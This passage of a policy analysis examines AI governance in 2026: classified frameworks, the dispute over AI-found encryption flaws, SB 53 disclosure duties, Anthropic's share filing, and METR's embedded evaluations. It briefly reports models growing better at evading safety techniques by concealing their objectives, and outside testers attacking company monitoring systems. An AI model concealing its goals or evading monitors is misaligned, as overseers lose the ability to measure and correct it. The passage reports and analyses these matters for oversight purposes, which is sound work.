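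Protect Democracy requested the documents on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It asked for the unclassified rules, the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified tests. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI labs about which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access.

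The government withheld the framework under several exemptions, including the law's exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, although the government could have classified the document afterward. It withheld the messages about partners, which would show who got early access to models, partly as confidential commercial information. It had compiled the partners' names from companies' customer lists, so releasing them would reveal who buys from those companies.

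Critics on the right and the left call the result licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a technology think tank on the right, argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary approval system and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the finished framework as voluntary "in name only".

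The label fits what happened in June, when the government took one model off the market and chose the first buyers of another. It is harder to apply the label to the framework, because both cases came before the framework was finished and outsiders can't read its terms. The system is worse for companies than ordinary licensing in one respect, since ordinary licensing usually has published criteria and a way to appeal.

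### The encryption flaws found in late 2026

Anthropic had been open about earlier discoveries in cryptography. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, and public attacks would show which of the new methods deserved trust.

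The companies handled their next findings differently because they involved cryptography that people already rely on. On December 2, the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum methods, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In one notice, it called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

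OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) disclosing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both said they would move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

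They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not reveal their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement announced no pause and didn't mention the reported request for one. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort to calm people down. The White House promoted the statement alongside one from the director of national intelligence, after a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared.

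There is a good argument for this secrecy. Naming a weak algorithm would show attackers where to look, and people can follow the advice to switch without knowing which one it is. But the companies could have made their claim checkable later, as Anthropic did in April when it published hashes of unfixed software flaws, and they included nothing similar in the December statement.

The companies defended continuing their research by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In a Fortune essay that week, she had supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If adversaries find the flaws anyway, a pause mostly keeps defenders from learning about them.

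Her argument is strongest against a long pause. A short pause might still help if it kept a working attack from leaking while people replaced their systems. Even these two well-informed companies will need until 2027 to replace theirs. But a pause can't remove flaws that have always existed, and an adversary may already know about them.

Three days after the statement, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that keep it secure. New safeguards cover Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and apply even to security professionals Anthropic has verified. The company expects them to affect fewer than six in every 100,000 sessions on Opus, but gives no estimate for the other two models.

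We can learn little from that figure about the effect on cryptographers, because they make up a tiny share of users. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may block permitted work, including designing new cryptography and research in number theory. Goldwasser's argument against a government pause also applies to this rule, since outside researchers who test cryptography are doing legitimate research too. The companies had written that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." Under the new policy, cryptographers outside Anthropic can't use its best models to make those attempts, though its staff can.

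Anthropic announced the rule and described its scope and likely errors, which is much better than how it introduced Fable 5's hidden safeguard. But it didn't say in the announcement whether officials had asked for the rule, so a mathematician whose work the rule blocks can't tell whether to complain to Anthropic or to the government.

### Who can contest a secret reason?

The company usually knows most about the restriction and can challenge an order in court. Anthropic had already sued over the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a security risk. In September, a divided federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That case concerned military purchasing rather than sales to the public, but it suggests that a challenge to the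 June order would have been slow and uncertain. Anthropic got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

The executive order gives customers and excluded competitors no enforceable rights, and a company that officials leave off a list of trusted partners may never learn why. Members of Congress can demand documents and hold hearings, but, as Protect Democracy argues, they can't properly oversee a program whose terms they haven't seen.

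A freedom of information lawsuit at least lets a judge review the government's decision to withhold records, and the judge can inspect them privately. But these lawsuits are slow, and Protect Democracy told the court that the value of these records is "measured in weeks". The law also covers only government records, so nobody can use it to make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over its own account of what officials asked for.

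Independent experts can sometimes contest a secret reason for a restriction without seeing the documents. Stamos could judge the Fable 5 finding because other models could do the same thing. Cryptographers may eventually find the flaws from December themselves, although one of the best tools can no longer be used to search for them.

An informal government request is the hardest to challenge. Export-control orders and classified documents come from officials whose legal powers a court can examine, but when a company agrees to a request, there may be no government decision to appeal. The company can also describe the restriction as its own choice.

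## What does the law require companies to disclose, and what does it forbid them to say?

The law may require a company to publish its risk assessments and forbid it to mislead people about them, whether the company restricts a model at the government's request or on its own initiative. But none of the laws discussed here requires a company to tell the public its true reason for a product decision. California's SB 53, the most specific of these laws, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers only very large-scale dangers. Older laws on advertising and share sales cover more subjects, but they mainly protect customers and investors.

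### What SB 53 makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, which includes all the major American companies. They must produce four kinds of document:

- **A safety framework.** It describes how the company tests for catastrophic risk, where it sets its thresholds and how the results enter into a decision to release a model. The company must follow the framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
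- **A transparency report for each new model.** This is due by the day of release. It gives the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.
- **A summary of the risks from using its own models internally.** The company sends this to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.
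- **Reports of critical safety incidents.** These go to the same office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The public can't use California's public records law to get the last two.

A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means letting outsiders use it. A restricted release counts, so the requirement covers a model like Claude Mythos Preview even if only about 50 organizations get access. Keeping a model inside the company does not count, nor does giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved before release.

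The law also doesn't require a company to tell users when a restriction affects them. Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the system card from the first day, which may have been enough to comply with SB 53.

A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than OpenAI's policy, under which a reader may not be able to tell whether OpenAI removed material to protect its business or the public. However, these rules don't reveal a commercial motive that the company never wrote down.

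### What SB 53 forbids companies to say

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their framework. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so it should also cover interviews and social media posts. It applies to exaggerating a risk as well as denying one. Critics accused OpenAI of hyping the danger of GPT-2 for publicity, and a company that knowingly exaggerated a catastrophic risk in this way today would be breaking the law.

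The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. This definition leaves out the mental health concerns behind ChatGPT's safety router and the sexualized images that Grok produced.

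An exception protects statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely overestimates a danger is therefore protected only if its estimate was reasonable. Lawmakers added the exception during the bill's passage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

To see how the ban works, suppose a company offers a model only to chosen partners, and every sentence of its explanation is false. The example is invented, though it partly overlaps with the debate over Mythos Preview.

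| Statement | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself." | Yes | It describes a catastrophic risk as the law defines it |
| "Criminals could use it to write exploits." | Doubtful | A person would be directing the attack |
| "Our safety framework did not require this restriction." | Yes | It concerns compliance, if this is the framework published under SB 53 |
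| "We restricted the model to prevent a catastrophe." | Arguably | It concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, but what makes it false is the motive |
| "We have enough computers to serve everyone." | No | It concerns capacity |

The fourth statement is the safety rationale itself. If the company had restricted the model only because it was short of computers, the state could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception wouldn't help, since the company would know its stated reason was false. But the state would have to prove the motive, probably from internal messages. If danger and cost both contributed, as they seem to have done with Mythos Preview, the statement is true but incomplete. The state would have to show that leaving out the cost made it misleading, which is a much weaker case.

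The second row may be more surprising, because SB 53 covers hacking by a model acting largely alone. Much of the worry about Mythos Preview was that people would use it to attack software before anyone could fix the flaws, and false claims about that more ordinary danger could fall outside the ban.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception reduces that incentive, and companies can't be completely silent because they must publish a transparency report. But the objection still holds for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary and often more candid, because an executive who says nothing there can't break the rule.

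### Employees who report, and the penalties

SB 53 also protects some employees. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company may not punish or silence an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

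If employees show in court that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have punished them even without the report. This is one of the few cases where the law makes a company defend its real reason for a decision.

These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A finance manager who knows that a "safety" delay was really about costs probably isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but giving the public an incomplete reason usually isn't a violation.

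Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company would probably fear the embarrassment and the investigation more than the fine.

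### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and the best-known allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its developers, for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

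OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said a model needed those safeguards only if it combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI had admitted to having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

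It's hard to say who was right. OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along, but it explained that reading when the model came out, and readers of the framework could easily have understood it differently. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known. The case shows the weakness of a law that holds companies to rules they write themselves, since a company can reduce its legal risk by writing vaguer ones.

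### OpenAI's two frameworks

Three months later, OpenAI separated its legal obligations from its voluntary practices. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and also serves as the public summary of its European one. The older Preparedness Framework remains company policy and, according to OpenAI's launch post (2026), the basis for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

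The split matters because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its legal framework, but not necessarily for breaking its other policies. Some of OpenAI's most useful promises are in its voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and to publish details of its assessments, but does not explicitly promise to publish its reasoning. The legal framework also does not explicitly include the rule behind the slowing of Astra, which requires safeguards for a model that reaches the Critical level even while it is still in development.

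The legal framework is also cautiously worded. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and applies many measures "as appropriate". OpenAI describes most of the framework's levels for loss of control as exploratory and likely to change. The attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise worded this way.

This arrangement has a reasonable defense. If every ambitious promise could lead to a fine, companies would make fewer of them, and OpenAI would probably cut its voluntary policy down to match its legal one. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also still applies to what OpenAI says about its voluntary policy.

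### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will require similar documents from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

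The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
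| What the public sees | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials see | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Filings and incident reports | Full framework and model reports |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | State authorities, including the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
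| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European public may see less than Californians do, but the European regulator sees much more. It can also demand documents and fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, so it could perhaps require more than the act does.

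The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 specifies that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

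### Claims to customers and investors

Consumer-protection law is older and covers far more than catastrophic risks. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. States have similar laws.

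These rules apply more easily when a company hides a restriction than when it gives a false reason for one. If the ChatGPT subscribers who complained in August 2026 about getting a smaller model were right, they were misinformed about the product they had paid for, whatever OpenAI's motive was. A false safety reason is harder to challenge, because the company can answer that customers buy a product for what it does and wouldn't have chosen differently if they had known why a feature was missing. The rules are also harder to apply when a company withholds a model altogether, because most of the people it may have misled never bought anything.

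Under securities law, a company's liability for a false statement depends partly on whether the statement would matter to a reasonable investor, and the reason for a safety decision often would. Anthropic's investors, for example, will want to know how long its November pause in releasing new advanced models might last, which depends on the reason for it. If a company in that position cited safety when it was really short of computers or had a product that didn't work, investors who lost money by relying on the false reason might have a claim.

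The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a statement of opinion in a share offering can be false if the company doesn't hold that opinion. A company could therefore be liable for saying "We believe this restriction is necessary for safety" if its executives didn't believe it. In *Macquarie* (2024), the court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but a misleading half-truth can, so giving no reason for a decision is legally safer than giving a misleadingly incomplete reason.

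### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, shows what a company discloses when investors can sue. The cover describes the directors' balancing duty and the powers of the company's trust and founders. Mowshowitz's commentary summarizes a later part of the filing under the heading "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". After these disclosures, shareholders would find it hard to claim they weren't told that safety might reduce their returns.

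The risk factors include at least one example of such a cost. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the resulting dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This disclosure is important because Anthropic's release decisions depend on those measurements.

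Such warnings partly protect the company, since investors can't easily sue over a danger it described in advance. They are also addressed to shareholders. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for containing little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic also had to keep the filing up to date. On November 2, it added that it might soon reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI markedly accelerating progress, although it had not found that any current model exceeded that threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company said it had no plan to let Claude design and build later models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.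 It filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later.

杨 points out that in its disclosure about acceleration, Anthropic supports its claim to a technical advantage but also warns investors that new safety constraints could slow its business. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. On that reading, the progress that could trigger a safety delay is also central to the business plan.

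The filing also included commercial facts that system cards leave out. Rijo reports that about $5 billion of short-term computing contracts helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Anyone who suspects that a computing shortage influenced Anthropic's decisions now has evidence that computing capacity was expensive in those months. But the figures cover the whole company, so they can't be used to calculate what it would have cost to offer a particular model to the public.

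### A lawsuit that takes the warnings at their word

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint lists five practices it considers unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

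Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats AI companies' warnings of disaster as credible, whereas critics usually call them hype. After describing the companies' predictions, it says, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly, remarks by Altman and Musk dating back to 2014 and 2015, and a passage from Anthropic's share filing, amended two days earlier, warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

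The companies can't easily dismiss these warnings as exaggeration, especially the one in a securities filing, where a material falsehood would be illegal. But they can argue that admitting a risk doesn't make a business unlawful, since drug makers and airlines also describe grave dangers. The plaintiffs would answer that those industries need a regulator's approval before they sell anything. The older quotations are also weak evidence about today's products, because they concern AI in general. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

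Whatever the court decides, the suit gives company lawyers another reason to advise executives to say less about danger. Anthropic had little choice but to disclose serious risks in its share filing, because leaving one out could have made the document misleading. It has much more freedom when it explains a product decision in a blog post.

### When must a company give a reason?

SB 53 requires a justification when a company materially changes its framework or redacts a document, but not when it restricts, delays or retires a product. Even when a company must justify a change to its framework, it could leave out its main motive. It might cite advances in testing, for instance, when it mostly wanted to keep up with a rival. If the advances were real, it would be hard to prove that the company had broken the law.

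Europe's Code comes closest to requiring companies to give real reasons for their decisions. A company that signs it must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. It doesn't have to explain a decision to hold a model back, and the public may see only a summary.

Lawmakers had good reason to focus on releases, since a model that stays inside a company is less likely to hurt the public. But when a company presents a business decision as a safety measure, it is usually restricting or withholding something, and the law doesn't require it to explain why.

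## Who outside the company can check the stated reasons?

The law rarely requires a company to explain why it restricted a product, so the public has to rely on evaluators who have been given access to the company, the company's own employees, and a few research groups that score companies on what they disclose. None of them is responsible for finding out why a company made a decision, but they can check some of the facts behind its explanation.

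### The terms for embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often got a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can check by querying the finished product. Apollo wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to internal models, data or staff. Apollo had an interest in the idea, since it was working toward becoming an embedded evaluator itself. But the argument does apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before the public could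 test it.

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had chosen METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees got company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more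 limited rights to publish.

Anthropic said it needed evaluators because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Someone would need that information to find out how far a shortage of computers explained the decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

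OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a finding about a launch is much less useful once the product has been on sale for months.

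METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied widely, even within a few months. For its September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic block publication. The table compares those two projects with METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and with the newer embedded arrangements.

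| Work in 2026 | What evaluators could see | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 test, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 business days with the model | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact, but removed nothing |
| Research speed study, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
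| METR's embedded team, from October | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No veto, some redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redactions and requests for delay |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review based on only one document, and it removed a great deal from the study that used its internal data. An evaluator with better access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but more of the supporting evidence is then secret.

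### How independent is METR?

The newsletter writer SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) a month before Anthropic announced the details, and answered no. Gyges thought METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

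The comparison with banking is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, while Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement.

METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it used free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But METR can't do this kind of work unless companies let it in, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

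In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

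Reviewing a company's stated reasons as well as its decision is a useful model for checking a safety rationale, because a company can make the right decision and defend it badly.

METR has also tested claims about safeguards. Early in 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. Such work can show whether a safeguard is as strong as the company believes, but not why the company delayed a product until the safeguard was ready.

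Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face and lead author of OpenAI's 2019 study of GPT-2's release, said that access isn't enough by itself. EconoTimes reports that she also wanted expert evaluators and tests that others could repeat. Such tests are very hard to repeat when the evidence is secret.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

METR published its largest study of a single company on November 5. The work at Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October and took roughly as much labor as two or three full-time employees would provide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it received metrics on training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access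 exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer this access.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

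The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. That lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

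METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a person can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for a training run. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October.

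A reader with only the published numbers could believe that progress had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled. METR's narrower conclusion also relies on evidence the reader can't see.

### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the redactions in a table, but some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

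Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a safety rationale, since Anthropic has long warned that less careful developers could build dangerous systems. It also matches the company's commercial interest, because information that helps a competitor catch up is ordinarily a trade secret. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. He also admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

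Anthropic's motives were therefore mixed, by its own account, and the two reasons would justify removing much of the same text. Someone would have to read the removed text to find a passage that only one of the reasons could justify removing. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

It's hard to argue that Anthropic removed only what embarrassed it, because the conclusion it let METR publish brought the company closer to a safety threshold that could slow it down. But a company about to sell shares might also welcome an outsider's report that its products were improving twice as fast.

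METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Of everything METR meant to examine, this would have revealed the most to outsiders about the company's priorities. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety work, but the omission is more troubling than a redaction, which would at least have left METR knowing the result.

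Anthropic has sometimes explained its redactions more precisely. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gave two grounds for removing text: that it could help people misuse AI, and that it would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." A footnote at one gap cites "intellectual property protection", so readers can tell that the reason for that redaction was commercial.

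Anthropic also promised in that document to ask everyone who reviewed the full text, inside and outside the company, to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is sensible because reviewers who have seen both versions can tell whether a paragraph removed as dangerous really is dangerous, and the public can learn their judgment without seeing the paragraph.

The practice has been uneven, though. In March, METR saw an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review. For the February Risk Report, Anthropic gave METR no redactions to comment on. A company can avoid redacting a document by leaving sensitive material out from the start, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

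Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for allowing the study at all but wanted fewer redactions. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Unlike METR, Congress would not need Anthropic's consent, and it could read the trade secrets without publishing them.

### What the August Risk Report left out

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR had read, was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

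METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speedup as about two rather than less than two.

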